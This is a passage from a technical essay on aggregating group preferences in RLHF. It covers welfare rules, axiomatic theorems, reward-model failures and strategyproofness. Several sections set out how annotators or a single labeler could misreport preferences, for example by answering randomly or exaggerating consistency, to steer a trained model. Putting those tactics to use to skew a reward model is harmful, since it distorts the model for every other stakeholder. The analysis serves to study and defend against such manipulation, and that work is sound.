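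The guarantee depends on which outcome counts as zero. If zero were each group's worst response instead of the reference model, A, B and C would be worth (6, 0), (3, 2) and (0, 3). The Nash rule would still choose B, but the specialists would get exactly half of their best gain. The utilitarian sum would choose A, which gives the newcomers zero gain.

### From axioms back to rules

A characterization theorem shows that only one rule satisfies a given list of properties. Bosmans and Ooghe state Hammond's 1976 theorem that leximin is the only criterion that satisfies equal treatment, strong Pareto and Hammond equity.

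The proof for two groups starts by comparing (5, 6) with (4, 100). Group 1 is worse off than group 2 in both profiles and prefers the first. By Hammond equity, (4.5, 5.5) is at least as good as (4, 100), and by strong Pareto, (5, 6) is better than (4.5, 5.5), so (5, 6) is better than (4, 100). The same steps work whenever one profile has a higher minimum, after swapping the groups if necessary. If the minimums are equal, the profile with the higher maximum is better by strong Pareto, so the rule is leximin.

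With more groups, the same axiom has much stronger consequences. Suppose the rewards are (1, 100, 100). Hammond equity supports a move to (1.1, 1.5, 100), which affects only groups 1 and 2 and helps the worse-off one. It also supports a further move to (1.2, 1.5, 1.5). Together, the two moves raise group 1's reward by 0.2 and lower each of the other groups' rewards by 98.5. *Equity in Two Person Situations* (Hammond, 1979) proves a general version. If all choices that affect only two people are equitable in leximin's sense, then all choices must be equitable in that sense, given Arrow-style independence and no restriction on people's welfare.

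Anyone who shares Sen's view that leximin is persuasive for two people but not for many therefore has to give up one of the other conditions or reject absolute priority even between two people. I think the second option is easier, because the hundred-point loss already looks excessive when only one group bears it.

Other theorems start from what a developer can compare. In *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability*, d'Aspremont and Gevers describe how axioms restrict the information a rule may use. In 1977 they proved that if gains are comparable between people but levels are not, the sum is the only rule that satisfies strong Pareto, equal treatment and Arrow's independence condition. Suppose two profiles have the same total, such as (10, 1) and (7, 4). Since levels are not comparable, subtracting 7 from group 1's rewards and 1 from group 2's in both profiles doesn't change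 their ranking. This leaves (3, 0) and (0, 3), which differ only in who gets what. Equal treatment makes these tie, so the original profiles tie too. Profiles with equal totals therefore always tie, and strong Pareto ranks larger totals higher.

If only levels are comparable, a similar list of axioms leads to leximin, provided it also includes independence from unaffected groups and a minimal concern for equity. Without the equity axiom, the list would also allow leximin's mirror image, which gives priority to the best-off.

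Mandal and Gan add the case in which only ratios matter. Only the Nash product satisfies their four axioms for reinforcement learning (described in the case for Nash bargaining), as long as each state offers at least four actions. A language model has far more than four possible responses to any prompt, so it meets this condition. Maxmin fails their ratio axiom. If we divide the specialists' rewards by ten, every ratio between two policies' rewards stays the same, but the best response under maxmin changes from C to A.

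They also test generalized Gini welfare, which sorts the groups from worst-off to best-off and gives larger weights to the worse-off groups. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, A scores 3.7, B scores 4.2 and C scores 4. The rule satisfies strong Pareto when every weight is positive, but it too fails the ratio axiom.

Preference comparisons alone don't satisfy the assumptions of any of these theorems. The theorem for the sum applies if the developer also assumes that all groups choose equally consistently, and the theorem for the Nash product applies if the developer sets each group's reward for the reference model to zero.

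### Properties that conflict

No rule satisfies Hammond equity, strong Pareto and continuity together. By Hammond equity, (4.01, 4.02) is at least as good as (4, 100), and this remains true as the first two numbers shrink toward 4. Continuity then makes (4, 4) at least as good as (4, 100), which contradicts strong Pareto. Someone who wants absolute priority for the worst-off therefore has to choose between leximin, which is discontinuous, and maxmin, which can ignore improvements for groups that are not the worst-off. Bosmans and Ooghe give a characterization of maxmin to match Hammond's. For two groups, the argument above shows why a rule that satisfies weak Pareto, continuity and Hammond equity must rank by the minimum alone.

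No rule can guarantee that new options will never hurt any group, unless it can discard reward. If the only response is worth (4, 9), every rule has to use it, and the same goes for (9, 4). When both are available, the guarantee would require a policy worth (9, 9), which doesn't exist. Bargaining theorists avoid this problem by assuming that a rule can discard reward. An egalitarian rule could then give both groups 4 points when only one response is available and 6.5 when it can flip a coin between the two. Both groups gain from the new option, but only because the developer had deliberately made the model worse for one group beforehand.

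Giving each group its guaranteed share can also conflict with maximizing the minimum score. C has the highest minimum because it alone gives both groups at least 4 points, but it gives the specialists less than half of their best score.

### When learning reverses a unanimous preference

All four rules satisfy weak Pareto, so a response that every group prefers to another can't lose to it. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves that a reward model trained on pooled comparisons can violate even this property.

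The rewards studied are linear, meaning that each reward is a weighted sum of numbers, called features, that describe the response. This corresponds to keeping a language model's internal representation of a text fixed and training only a final layer on top of it.

In the following version of their example, each response has two features. Of the people comparing responses, 70% weight the features 1 and 3, and the other 30% weight them −1 and 0. Everyone always chooses the response they prefer. The number $\varepsilon$ is very small, and the full example includes near-copies of $a$ and $b$.

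| Response | Features | Majority's reward | Minority's reward | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | (2, 1) | 5 | −2 | 1.15 |
| $b$ | (1, 1) | 4 | −1 | 0.58 |
| $c$ | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $c'$ | $(-\varepsilon, \varepsilon/2)$ | $0.5\varepsilon$ | $\varepsilon$ | $-0.58\varepsilon$ |

Everyone prefers $c'$ to $c$, yet the fitted reward ranks $c$ higher. The groups rank $a$, $b$ and $c$ in opposite orders, and the pooled rewards that fit these choices best are evenly spaced. The first feature takes the values 2, 1 and 0, so it produces this spacing by itself, and training gives almost no weight to the second feature, which is the majority's reason for preferring $c'$. The comparison between $c$ and $c'$ could correct this, but the two responses have such similar features that getting their order wrong barely increases the loss.

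(The published proof gives the majority weights of 1 and 1, with which they would prefer $c$. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, point out that the proof contains an incorrect parameter value and that correcting it is enough to establish the theorem.)

The result covers the Bradley-Terry loss and many other convex losses. Replacing the votes on each pair with the majority's choice doesn't help, since every linear rule that uses only majority preferences can reverse a unanimous preference. Without the linear restriction, Bradley-Terry training ranks responses by Borda score and respects unanimity when people compare all pairs equally often. The failure therefore comes from scoring every response with the same small set of weights.

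Ge and colleagues propose a repair that fills the ranking from the top. Of the responses that a linear reward can place at each position without reversing a unanimous preference, it chooses the one with the most head-to-head wins. It assumes that each person's own ranking is linear. Nasipuri and colleagues drop that assumption and let each response's reward deviate slightly from the linear formula. Those deviations are useless for new responses, so the paper also trains a purely linear reward with a penalty for each violation. On a dataset of real preferences, this linear reward reduced violations of unanimous and majority preferences by a modest 16% compared with ordinary linear training.

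Larger reward models don't remove the problem in principle. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) shows that the failure can also occur with polynomial rewards of any fixed degree and with small neural networks that have one hidden layer. Its examples use more responses as the reward model becomes more flexible. The theorems show that a bad dataset exists for each such model, but they don't show that developers are likely to collect one, and nobody has shown how often large reward models fail this way.

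Hollender and Kraiczy prove that, under suitable assumptions, linear training respects unanimity if the feature differences between compared responses all have the same length and point equally often in every direction. Real comparisons are far from meeting this condition, but a developer could come closer by collecting more of the rare kinds.

### Do separate reward models avoid the problem?

Training a separate reward model for each group keeps disagreement between groups out of the training step. If every model ranks $c'$ above $c$, then maxmin, leximin, the sum and the Nash product all do too. Separate models also preserve information that even a perfectly flexible pooled model would lose. In an example from Zhong and colleagues, half the population values three options at 1, 0.5 and 0, and the other half values them at 0, 0.5 and 1. Pooled comparisons are tied for every pair, so they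 can't identify the middle option as a compromise. With separate rewards, the maxmin and Nash rules can identify it, although they rank it equal to a coin flip between the two extremes.

But a separate model can still misrank responses for its own group. Hollender and Kraiczy show this with a single person and a limit on the size of the reward model's weights. Suppose the person gives two features weights of 0.5 and 1, and the responses are $a = (1, 0)$, $b = (0, 0)$ and $c = (-0.1, 0.1)$. These are worth 0.5, 0 and 0.05 to the person, who therefore prefers $c$ to $b$. If the fitted weight vector must have length 1, training produces weights of about (1, 0.06), which give $c$ a reward of −0.09 and put it below $b$. Separating $a$ from the other two reduces the loss far more than ordering $b$ and $c$ correctly, so nearly all the weight goes to the first feature.

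Without the limit on weights, this person's fitted model would not reverse any pair. Multiplying their true weights by a large number brings the loss close to zero, while any weights that reverse a pair leave a loss of at least $\log 2$ on that pair. But developers often restrict weights to prevent overfitting, and small groups with little data need this restriction most.

Disagreement within a group has a similar effect, because large weights then increase the loss on the dissenters' choices. If the specialists were split 70/30, as in the example from Ge and colleagues, their reward model could reverse a preference they all share, and the error would carry over to every rule. A developer can look for such errors by collecting the pairs on which a group's annotators all agree and counting how many the group's reward model puts in the wrong order.

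## Whether stakeholders can gain by misreporting their preferences

So far we have assumed that every group reports its preferences honestly. But reward models are trained on people's answers, and people who know how a developer will combine the rewards may get a better outcome by misrepresenting what they want. A rule is strategyproof if no group can gain this way, whatever the other groups report. None of the maxmin rule, the utilitarian sum and the Nash rule is strategyproof, though the lies that help a group differ between rules, and some help much more than others.

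### What the impossibility theorems allow

The philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved in the 1970s that hardly any voting rule is strategyproof. Their theorem covers rules that take a ranking from each voter and pick one option. If at least three options can win and the rule is strategyproof, meaning no voter can ever gain from a false ranking, then one voter is a dictator whose favorite always wins.

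In 1977 Gibbard extended the result to rules that use lotteries. He showed that any strategyproof rule of this kind is a random mixture of rules that each either depend on a single voter's ranking or choose between two fixed options. If the rule must also pick any option that everyone ranks first, it has to be a random dictatorship, which draws one voter with fixed probabilities and selects that voter's favorite. Voters can't gain by misreporting under a random dictatorship, because a ballot matters only if it is drawn, and then the option it ranks first is chosen.

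In the running example, a random dictatorship is the coin flip between A and C. This coin flip is worse than B for the newcomers and no better for the specialists.

Reward models contain more information than rankings. Wojtowicz and colleagues say that listing every strategyproof rule that uses this information is an open problem, but they prove that a rule is strategyproof if and only if it always gives each group its favorite policy from a menu that depends only on the other groups' reports. The utilitarian sum fails this test. C is on the newcomers' menu because they could get it by misreporting, but an honest report gets them A.

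### A profitable lie under each rule

The table shows one successful lie for each rule in the running example. The other group reports honestly, and the reference model is the fallback, with a reward of zero.

| Rule | Liar | True rewards for A, B, C | Reported rewards | Honest policy | Policy after the lie | Liar's true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Newcomers | 1, 3, 4 | 4, 12, 16 | A | C | 4 instead of 1 |
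| Maxmin | Specialists | 10, 7, 4 | 5, 3.5, 2 | C | B 80%, C 20% | 6.4 instead of 4 |
| Nash | Specialists | 10, 7, 4 | 10, 5, 1 | B | A 25%, B 75% | 7.75 instead of 7 |

Under the sum, a group can gain by exaggerating. The specialists can respond by multiplying their own rewards by four, which makes the sum select A again, and the newcomers can then exaggerate further. If reports have an upper limit, every group has a reason to report at the limit, and the reports no longer show who cares more.

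Under maxmin, a group can gain by under-reporting its rewards. If the specialists halve their reported rewards, they appear to get only 2 points from C, so the rule moves toward B until both groups appear to get 3.2. They would gain even more by dividing their reported rewards by ten, because the rule would then choose A and give them the full 10 points. This is a weakness in a rule meant to protect the worst-off, because the lie benefits the better-off group.

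Multiplying all of a group's rewards by the same number doesn't affect the Nash rule, so the specialists have to change the proportions by making the compromises look worse compared with their favorite. B's reported product then falls from 21 to 15, and a lottery with some chance of A scores slightly higher, at about 15.6. If the specialists exaggerate further and claim that B is 10 points worse than the reference model and C is 20 points worse, the Nash rule chooses A, their favorite, outright.

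Normalization stops a group from gaining by exaggerating its whole scale, but the group can still gain by misreporting how much it likes one option relative to the others. Suppose specialists make up 60% of users, and the developer rescales each group's rewards to run from 0 to 1 before taking a population-weighted sum. A scores 0.6, B about 0.57 and C 0.4, so A wins. If the newcomers pretend to like B as much as C, B's score rises to 0.7, so B wins and they get 3 points instead of 1. The rank-based methods that Alamdari and colleagues propose are also unaffected by exaggerated scales, but a group can still submit a false ranking.

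### How annotators would tell these lies

A group's rewards are learned from its annotators' choices, so annotators can exaggerate those rewards by choosing more consistently or understate them by choosing less consistently.

An honest newcomer picks C over B 73% of the time. To make the group's rewards look four times as large, newcomers would have to pick C about 98% of the time. In practice, they would always choose the response they prefer, even when the preference is slight. This hardly feels like lying, and an honest group that chooses more consistently would produce the same data.

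To halve their rewards, specialists would have to pick A over B 82% of the time instead of 95%, which they could do by answering 30% of those comparisons at random. For A against C, where the true gap is six points, answering about 9% at random would be enough. Getting the proportions exactly right takes some coordination, but specialists could roughly halve their rewards just by answering carelessly.

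Under Nash bargaining, the lie is more selective. Specialists would choose A over B almost every time but pick C over the reference model's answers 73% of the time instead of 98%. They have to know which responses are the likely compromises, so this lie requires more information than the other two.

### Distorted utilities in bargaining

Economists studied this kind of misreporting long before reward models existed. In the tariff negotiation described earlier, the Nash solution gave a risk-averse candidate country a tariff of 1/3 instead of 1/2. The candidate can get 1/2 by pretending to be risk-neutral.

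Vincent Crawford and Hal Varian showed in 1979 that when two people use Nash bargaining to divide a single good and must report concave utility functions, which rule out a liking for risk, each does best to report a linear function, whatever the other reports. They then split the good equally, whatever their real attitudes to risk. This is fairly benign when dividing money, where an equal split is sensible. It is less reassuring for language models, because responses differ in many ways at once and there may be no obvious equal split.

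In 1981, Richard Kihlstrom, Alvin Roth and David Schmeidler proved the result that explains the candidate's incentive. When two people bargain over riskless outcomes under the Nash solution, replacing one with someone more risk-averse never hurts the other.

The specialists' lie in the running example works the same way. They actually value B as much as a gamble with a 70% chance of A and a 30% chance of the reference model. They claim to value it only as much as a gamble with a 50% chance of each, which makes them look more willing to gamble on A, their favorite. The rule then has to give them more to keep them at the compromise.

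### What one strategic labeler can do

In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) analyze misreporting in RLHF. Each of $k$ labelers compares the same number of response pairs. A labeler's reward is a weighted sum of known features of the response, and the size of the weights has an upper limit. A strategic labeler picks false weights and answers every comparison as if those were their true weights.

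An example with two responses, $a$ and $b$, shows that MaxMin-RLHF is not strategyproof. Their features are (1/2, 1/2) and (3/4, 0). Labeler 1 cares only about the first feature, so $a$ is worth 0.5 to them and $b$ 0.75. Labeler 2 gives both features a weight of 1/2, so $a$ is worth 0.5 to them and $b$ 0.375. If both report honestly, the maxmin rule chooses $a$. Suppose labeler 1 instead claims to dislike the second feature, reporting weights of (1, −1), which lowers their reported value of $a$ to zero. If the policy must choose one response, it switches to $b$, and labeler 1 gets 0.75 instead of 0.5. If it can randomize, it gives $b$ about 57% of the time, and labeler 1 still gains.

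Reporting the same false weights also succeeds under pessimistic social welfare, Zhong and colleagues' cautious version of the utilitarian sum. If labeler 2 cares only about the second feature, honest reports give totals of 1 for $a$ and 0.75 for $b$. The false weights lower the total for $a$ to 0.5, so $b$ wins.

A single labeler can do much more damage than this. Suppose ten honest labelers each value response $a$ at about 0.1 and response $b$ at 0, while an eleventh values $a$ at 0 and $b$ at 0.01. Response $b$ also scores high on a feature that nobody cares about, and the eleventh labeler claims to care about it as strongly as the limit allows. This makes the reported total slightly higher for $b$ than for $a$, so the policy produces $b$. The real total drops from about 1 to 0.01, and the liar gains only 0.01. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that the loss can come arbitrarily close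 to the highest total possible.

The attack in this example works because the honest labelers report only a tenth of the strength they could. If they had all reported at the limit, one person could not have outvoted them. A developer could limit this attack by capping rewards tightly or rescaling them to a common range, but would lose information about who cares more.

### The cost of ruling out lies

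Requiring a strategyproof method can also lower the total reward. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with $k$ labelers, the total under any such method can be $1/k$ of the best possible, even with unlimited data.

The proof treats RLHF as an election and applies the Gibbard theorems. Suppose each of ten labelers has a different favorite, worth 1 to that labeler, and all share the same second choice, worth 0.99 to each. Everything else is worth almost nothing to them. A random dictatorship always picks someone's favorite, which has a total value of about 1, so it never selects the shared second choice, which has a total of 9.9. Adding rules that choose between two fixed options doesn't help, because with enough possible responses, the shared second choice can be one that is rarely among those options.

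When no reward is negative, a random dictatorship always reaches at least $1/k$ of the best total. Each labeler has a $1/k$ chance of getting their favorite response, and the labelers' favorites are together worth at least as much to them as any single shared response. The bound therefore can't be improved in that case. The worst-case loss is half the total with two groups, which a developer might accept, but 99% with a hundred.

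### Taking the median

To avoid this loss, Kleine Buening and colleagues give up exact strategyproofness and restrict the problem. Their method, Pessimistic Median of MLEs (maximum likelihood estimates), works as follows:

1. Estimate each labeler's feature weights from that labeler's comparisons, along with a range of plausible values.
2. For each feature, take the median of the labelers' weights.
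3. Score every policy under the least favorable medians that the plausible ranges allow, and choose the policy with the highest score.

The median protects against exaggeration. If five labelers give a feature weights of −2, 1, 2, 3 and 9, the median is 2, and it stays at 2 if the last labeler reports 900 instead of 9. The same lie would raise the average from 2.6 to about 181.

This protection relies on a strong assumption about the available policies. The average features they can reach must form a hyperrectangle, the many-dimensional version of a rectangle, so raising one feature never limits another. The best policy then maximizes every feature with a positive median and minimizes every feature with a negative one. Because only the signs matter, the method amounts to a majority vote on each feature, and a labeler who wants more of a feature cannot get it by pretending to want less.

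The features of real responses can rarely be chosen independently. For example, an answer cannot have the maximum amount of technical detail and also be as short as possible. When features conflict, the sizes of the medians matter as well as their signs, and a labeler may gain by overstating their preference on one feature to get the result they want on another.

With exact weights and a hyperrectangle, the method is strategyproof. Estimation errors can flip the sign of a median, which leaves a small incentive to lie. With $d$ features and $n$ comparisons per labeler, labeler $i$ can gain at most a constant times

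$$\kappa_i\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. The number $\kappa_i$ is large if the comparisons say little about some policy that a lie might produce. Ordinary guarantees for RLHF need good data only about the best policy, but here the data must cover all of them, since a liar could steer the method anywhere.

Kleine Buening and colleagues also bound how far the average reward falls short of the best possible. The shortfall is at most the sum of two terms, which are proportional to

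$$\sqrt{\frac{d\log(k/\delta)}{k}} \qquad \text{and} \qquad k\,\kappa^*\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $\kappa^*$ measures how poorly the comparisons cover the best policy. Estimation error produces the second term. Doubling the number of labelers roughly doubles it, so each of them would have to make about four times as many comparisons to compensate.

The first term is meant to shrink as labelers join, because the median should approach the average. It does if labelers' weights are spread symmetrically, but in a lopsided population it may not. If 70% of labelers give a feature a weight of 1 and 30% give it −5, the median is 1 and the average is −0.8, however many labelers there are. The method then maximizes a feature that the utilitarian sum would minimize. The median resists manipulation because making an extreme weight more extreme doesn't change it, but for the same reason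 it doesn't reflect how strongly the minority feels.

*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) measures a group's success by how often the policy gives the group's favorite response. Its method is not strategyproof, but each group does best to name its real favorite and can gain only a limited amount by misreporting the rest of its ranking.

### Approving and disapproving

The three rules differ more clearly if groups only approve or disapprove of each response. A group's reward is then the probability that the policy gives a response the group approves of.

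Take four groups and four responses. Group 1 approves of W and Z, group 2 of W and Y, group 3 of X, Y and Z, and group 4 only of X. Suppose group 3 pretends to dislike X:

| Rule | Group 3's reward if honest | Group 3's reward after the lie |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Leximin | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Nash | 0.5 | 0.75 |

Leximin and the Nash rule must both choose X some of the time because group 4 approves of nothing else. By hiding its approval of X, group 3 can still benefit when X is chosen while using its influence to get more of Y and Z, which leaves group 4 worse off.

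The utilitarian rule randomizes equally among the responses with the most approvals. Aziz, Bogomolnaia and Moulin (2017), in *Fair mixing*, note that it is strategyproof. Stakeholders cannot gain by withholding approval from a response they like, which can only make it less likely to be chosen, or by approving of one they dislike, which can only make it more likely. They also cannot exaggerate, because every approval counts the same. However, a minority gets nothing if its favorites never have the most approvals.

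They also show that leximin becomes strategyproof if a developer can exclude people from outcomes they claim to dislike. A sports club, for example, could refuse members entry to a class they said they couldn't attend. The Nash rule can still be manipulated even with exclusion. For a shared language model, exclusion would mean hiding a reply from some of its intended readers, which is hard to do without personalizing the model.

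Anna Bogomolnaia, Hervé Moulin and Richard Stong proved in 2005 that no rule can be strategyproof and Pareto optimal and also guarantee each of $n$ people an approved outcome at least $1/n$ of the time. *Distribution Rules under Dichotomous Preferences*, a 2021 paper by Florian Brandl and colleagues, strengthened the result by showing that with at least four options and six people, any strategyproof and Pareto optimal rule must sometimes give a person nothing.

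A developer with few groups can avoid this conflict. *Fair mixing* describes the conditional utilitarian rule, which gives each group an equal share of the probability and assigns that share to the group's approved responses with the most support overall. The rule is strategyproof and guarantees each group its $1/n$ share. It is also Pareto optimal with at most four groups or three responses, but it can be quite inefficient with many groups.

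### How much a lie can gain

Rules that are open to manipulation can differ widely in how much a stakeholder gains by lying. Aziz, Lederer and Vollen (2026), in *Approximate Strategyproofness in Approval-based Budget Division*, measure the largest factor by which a lie can multiply someone's reward. This factor can grow in proportion to the number of options under leximin, but it never exceeds 2 under the Nash rule, however many people or options there are.

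The proof uses the condition on the Nash policy described earlier. If one person's lie changes the policy, the sum over all people of their true reward after the lie divided by their true reward before it is at most $n$, the number of people.

One person's report, honest or not, can reduce the product of the other people's rewards by at most a factor of $e$, compared with leaving that person out. The others' ratios therefore multiply to at least $1/e$, so they add up to at least $(n-1)\,e^{-1/(n-1)}$, which is always more than $n-2$. Since all $n$ ratios add up to at most $n$, the liar's ratio is less than 2.

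The bound also covers reports that go beyond approval, as long as the reported utilities are concave and never negative. No coalition can more than double the reward of every member. These assumptions exclude the specialists' most extreme lie, in which they rated B and C below the reference model. With two groups, a lie still can't more than double a group's gain, because a group that reports honestly already gets at least half of its largest possible gain.

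Aziz, Lederer and Vollen also simulated elections with 100 voters and 10 options, using three ways of generating preferences. For each election they found the most profitable lie:

| Rule | Elections in which some lie pays | Average gain from the best lie |
|---|---|---|
| Leximin | 97–100% | 73–74% |
| Nash | 100% | 11–18% |

At least one voter could nearly always gain by misreporting under either the maxmin or the Nash rule, but the gains were much smaller under Nash. These gains are for the voter with the most to gain, who knows every other ballot and chooses the most profitable misreport. A real annotator would gain less, and under Nash the remaining benefit may be too small to justify the effort. This is one of the better practical arguments for Nash over maxmin, although the evidence comes from approval ballots rather than learned rewards.

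### A vote on each question

Ordinary pooled RLHF can be strategyproof. Wojtowicz and colleagues study a model that repeatedly chooses between two options, where everyone's utility is linear in a fixed set of features. If training and deployment involve the same mix of questions, the trained model has the same average effect on everyone as picking a random labeler for each question and following that labeler's choice.

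Suppose the labelers are also deterministic, so they always choose the option they prefer. Then each question gets its own vote, and nobody can gain by lying, because changing a vote can only make the labeler's preferred option less likely on that question and doesn't affect the others. If every labeler has the same chance of answering each question, the result is a random dictatorship, which a single trained model can reproduce or come arbitrarily close to.

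Noisy labelers again have an incentive to lie. Someone who slightly prefers an option might honestly choose it 73% of the time, but choosing it every time would pull the model further in their direction. Deterministic labelers already choose their preferred option every time, so they cannot exaggerate further.

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) appears to reach the opposite conclusion. It cites work by Siththaranjan and colleagues showing that annotators can gain by misreporting under the Borda count behind pooled RLHF. The conclusions differ because, after the reward model is trained, the policy is optimized for the highest-scoring response. All the responses are then compared with one another, so an annotator's answer about one pair can determine which response in another pair scores higher.

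In the running example, the pooled reward model ranks B first, with a Borda score of 53.7% against 52.9% for A. Specialists want A to win, and they can make that happen by choosing B over C only 80% of the time instead of 95%. B's score then drops to 49.9% and C's rises only to 47.2%, so A comes first and the specialists get 10 points instead of 7. In the setting that Wojtowicz and colleagues study, the same lie would only make the model give specialists C more often when the choice is between B and C.

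A vote on each question ignores how strongly people feel, even when it is strategyproof. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a random dictatorship can lose almost all achievable welfare, for example when a small group has a very strong preference and a large majority has a weak opposing one. In their four datasets, on kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language model responses, the loss was limited because such extreme conflicts did not arise.

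### Charging for influence

Payments can give stakeholders a reason to report honestly without giving up the highest total utility. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) adapts the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, which economists developed for auctions and public projects. Each labeler pays for the harm their report does to everyone else.

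In the running example, the specialists would get 10 points if the newcomers had no say. When the newcomers exaggerate and the sum switches to C, the specialists get only 4, so the newcomers pay a charge worth 6 points. The newcomers also get 4 points from C, so their net reward is $4 - 6 = -2$. If they report honestly, the policy stays at A, and they pay nothing and keep their 1 point.

Park and colleagues have labelers report probabilities instead of choosing one answer. One of their examples combines the reports by taking the lowest probability for each of two answers and rescaling the results to add up to 1. One labeler's true probabilities are (0.6, 0.4) and everyone else's are (0.2, 0.8), so honest reporting gives (1/3, 2/3). By reporting about (0.87, 0.13), the single labeler moves the result to (0.6, 0.4), which matches their true probabilities.

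Their mechanism instead chooses the result $p$ that is closest in total to all the reports $P_j$, according to some measure of distance $d$. Labeler $i$ then pays

$$\sum_{j \ne i} d(P_j, p) \;-\; \min_{p'} \sum_{j \ne i} d(P_j, p')$$

The second term doesn't depend on labeler $i$'s report. The first term plus labeler $i$'s own distance from the result is everyone's total distance. The mechanism minimizes this total when labeler $i$ tells the truth, so labeler $i$ does best by being honest, whatever the others do.

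The mechanism assumes that people can trade influence over the model for money at a known rate. This raises the problem of a common scale again, because a charge that deters a student may not deter a company. Park and colleagues suggest that a regulator could impose the charges as a tax, or that developers could adjust what they pay annotators. Kleine Buening and colleagues think payments are often impractical, and billing users for their feedback would be unusual.

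Other payment schemes reward informative answers instead of charging for influence. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points to Bayesian truth serum and related methods, which can encourage truthful reports even when there is no correct answer to check them against. These methods work better on inattentive annotators than on those determined to influence the model, since someone who cares enough about its behavior may be willing to lose a small bonus.

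### What real annotators' answers look like

These theorems and examples show when stakeholders can gain by misreporting, but not how often annotators misreport. A paid annotator may have little stake in the final model and no idea how the developer will combine the answers. An advocacy group that organizes its members to rate a chatbot's replies has a motive to misreport and a better chance of learning how the answers will be combined.

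Strategic misreporting is hard to detect because honest answers are already unreliable. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found that inconsistency in two RLHF datasets was systematic and biased in particular directions. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's judgment of whether content was harmful for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale.

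They attribute such answers to people having no real opinion, forming one on the spot or reading the question differently, none of which is an attempt to deceive. But under maxmin, noisy answers have the same effect as the specialists' lie. A developer could therefore give priority to a group whose annotators were confused, bored or strategic, and might not be able to tell which from the comparisons alone. Asking the same question twice would expose careless answers, but not consistent misreporting.

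## How groups are drawn and how well their rewards are learned

Someone has to decide who belongs to a group before a developer can fit a reward model for it. Zhong and colleagues take the groups and their weights as given, but redrawing the groups can change the policy even if nobody's preferences change.

### Splitting a group in two

Suppose the developer in the running example divides the specialists into engineers and scientists, who have identical preferences:

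| Response | Engineers | Scientists | Newcomers | Sum | Product | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 1 | **21** | 100 | 1 |
| B | 7 | 7 | 3 | 17 | **147** | 3 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 | 64 | **4** |

The utilitarian sum still favors A, and A's lead over B grows from 1 point to 4. The Nash rule moves from B to a lottery that picks A with probability 2/9 and B with probability 7/9, for which the product of the groups' rewards is about 150. The specialists' reward rises to 7.67 and the newcomers' falls to 2.56. If the developer divided the specialists into seven identical groups, the Nash rule would choose A outright. Maxmin still chooses C no matter how many copies of a group there are.

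Dividing the newcomers instead has the opposite effect. The sum then favors B, and the Nash rule uses B 4/9 of the time and C 5/9 of the time. When all groups have equal weight, the sum and the Nash rule therefore reward people for getting themselves listed as several groups.

Weighting by head count removes this incentive. If specialists are half of all users, the engineers and the scientists each get a weight of 1/4, and together they affect the weighted sum exactly as the undivided group did. The same is true of the Nash product if the weights are exponents. Head count doesn't affect the minimum, because the lowest reward is the same whether one person or a million people get it. A developer could multiply each group's rewards by its population share before taking the minimum, but then small groups would look worse off just because they are small.

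### Should a tiny group count as much as a large one?

If 99% of users were specialists, the head-count versions of the sum and the Nash rule would choose A, while maxmin would still choose C. For every newcomer who gained three points from the choice of C, 99 specialists would each lose six.

The argument for weighting groups by head count is that only individual people have moral claims. If a group of 99 and a group of 1 get equal weight, the lone member has 99 times as much influence as each member of the larger group. Using head count also means the developer doesn't have to argue about whether engineers and scientists are one group.

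However, a person's need is no weaker because few others share it. People who use screen readers may be a small fraction of a model's users, but an answer that relies on a diagram is useless to each of them. Head-count weights give such a group very little protection. Under the Nash rule with population shares as exponents, a group with 1% of the users is guaranteed only 1% of its largest possible gain. A group's share of the annotators may reflect who was easy to recruit, so a developer who wants head-count weights should count users instead.

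Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, distinguish two other reasons for giving someone extra weight. One is that the current data represent the person's preferences badly, which can change as more data come in. The other is a fixed judgment about what the application is for. For example, a tutoring assistant might prioritize students who want guiding questions over those who want short answers.

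Weighting groups by head count seems the better default when they differ over style and everyone can use every answer. It is harder to defend when a small group can't use the answer the majority prefers.

### People hidden inside a group

A group's reward is an average over its members, so a group can look well served when some of its members are not. Suppose the newcomers are half schoolchildren and half adult beginners, who find the plainest answers patronizing:

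| Response | Specialists | Newcomers (average) | Schoolchildren | Adult beginners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| B | 7 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 7 | 1 |

With two groups, maxmin chooses C and appears to guarantee everyone 4 points, but the adult beginners get only 1. With three groups, it chooses B 75% of the time and C 25%. Schoolchildren and adult beginners then get 3.25 points each, and specialists get 6.25.

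The head-count sum doesn't change, because the average of the subgroups' averages, weighted by size, is the average for the whole group. The Nash rule's result can change, because head-count exponents protect it only against splits between people who agree. Two people with rewards of 7 and 1 have an average of 4 but a geometric mean of about 2.6, so C scores lower under the Nash rule once the developer separates them.

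For a fixed policy, dividing groups more finely can never raise the lowest reward and often lowers it. If every person were a separate group, maxmin would serve whoever was worst off, who might have very unusual tastes or have answered at random. Each group would also have less data for learning its reward model. In MaxMin-RLHF, the developer makes this tradeoff by setting the number of groups.

### What one comparison per person can't show

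Many preference datasets do not record who made each comparison, so a developer can't tell whether two comparisons came from the same person. In the earlier example, one response is worth 2 points to everyone, and the other is worth 3 to half the population and 1 to the rest. If each person compares them once, each response wins half the time, as it would if everyone were indifferent between the two. The Nash and maxmin rules both rank the first response higher in the divided population, but rank the two equally in the indifferent one.

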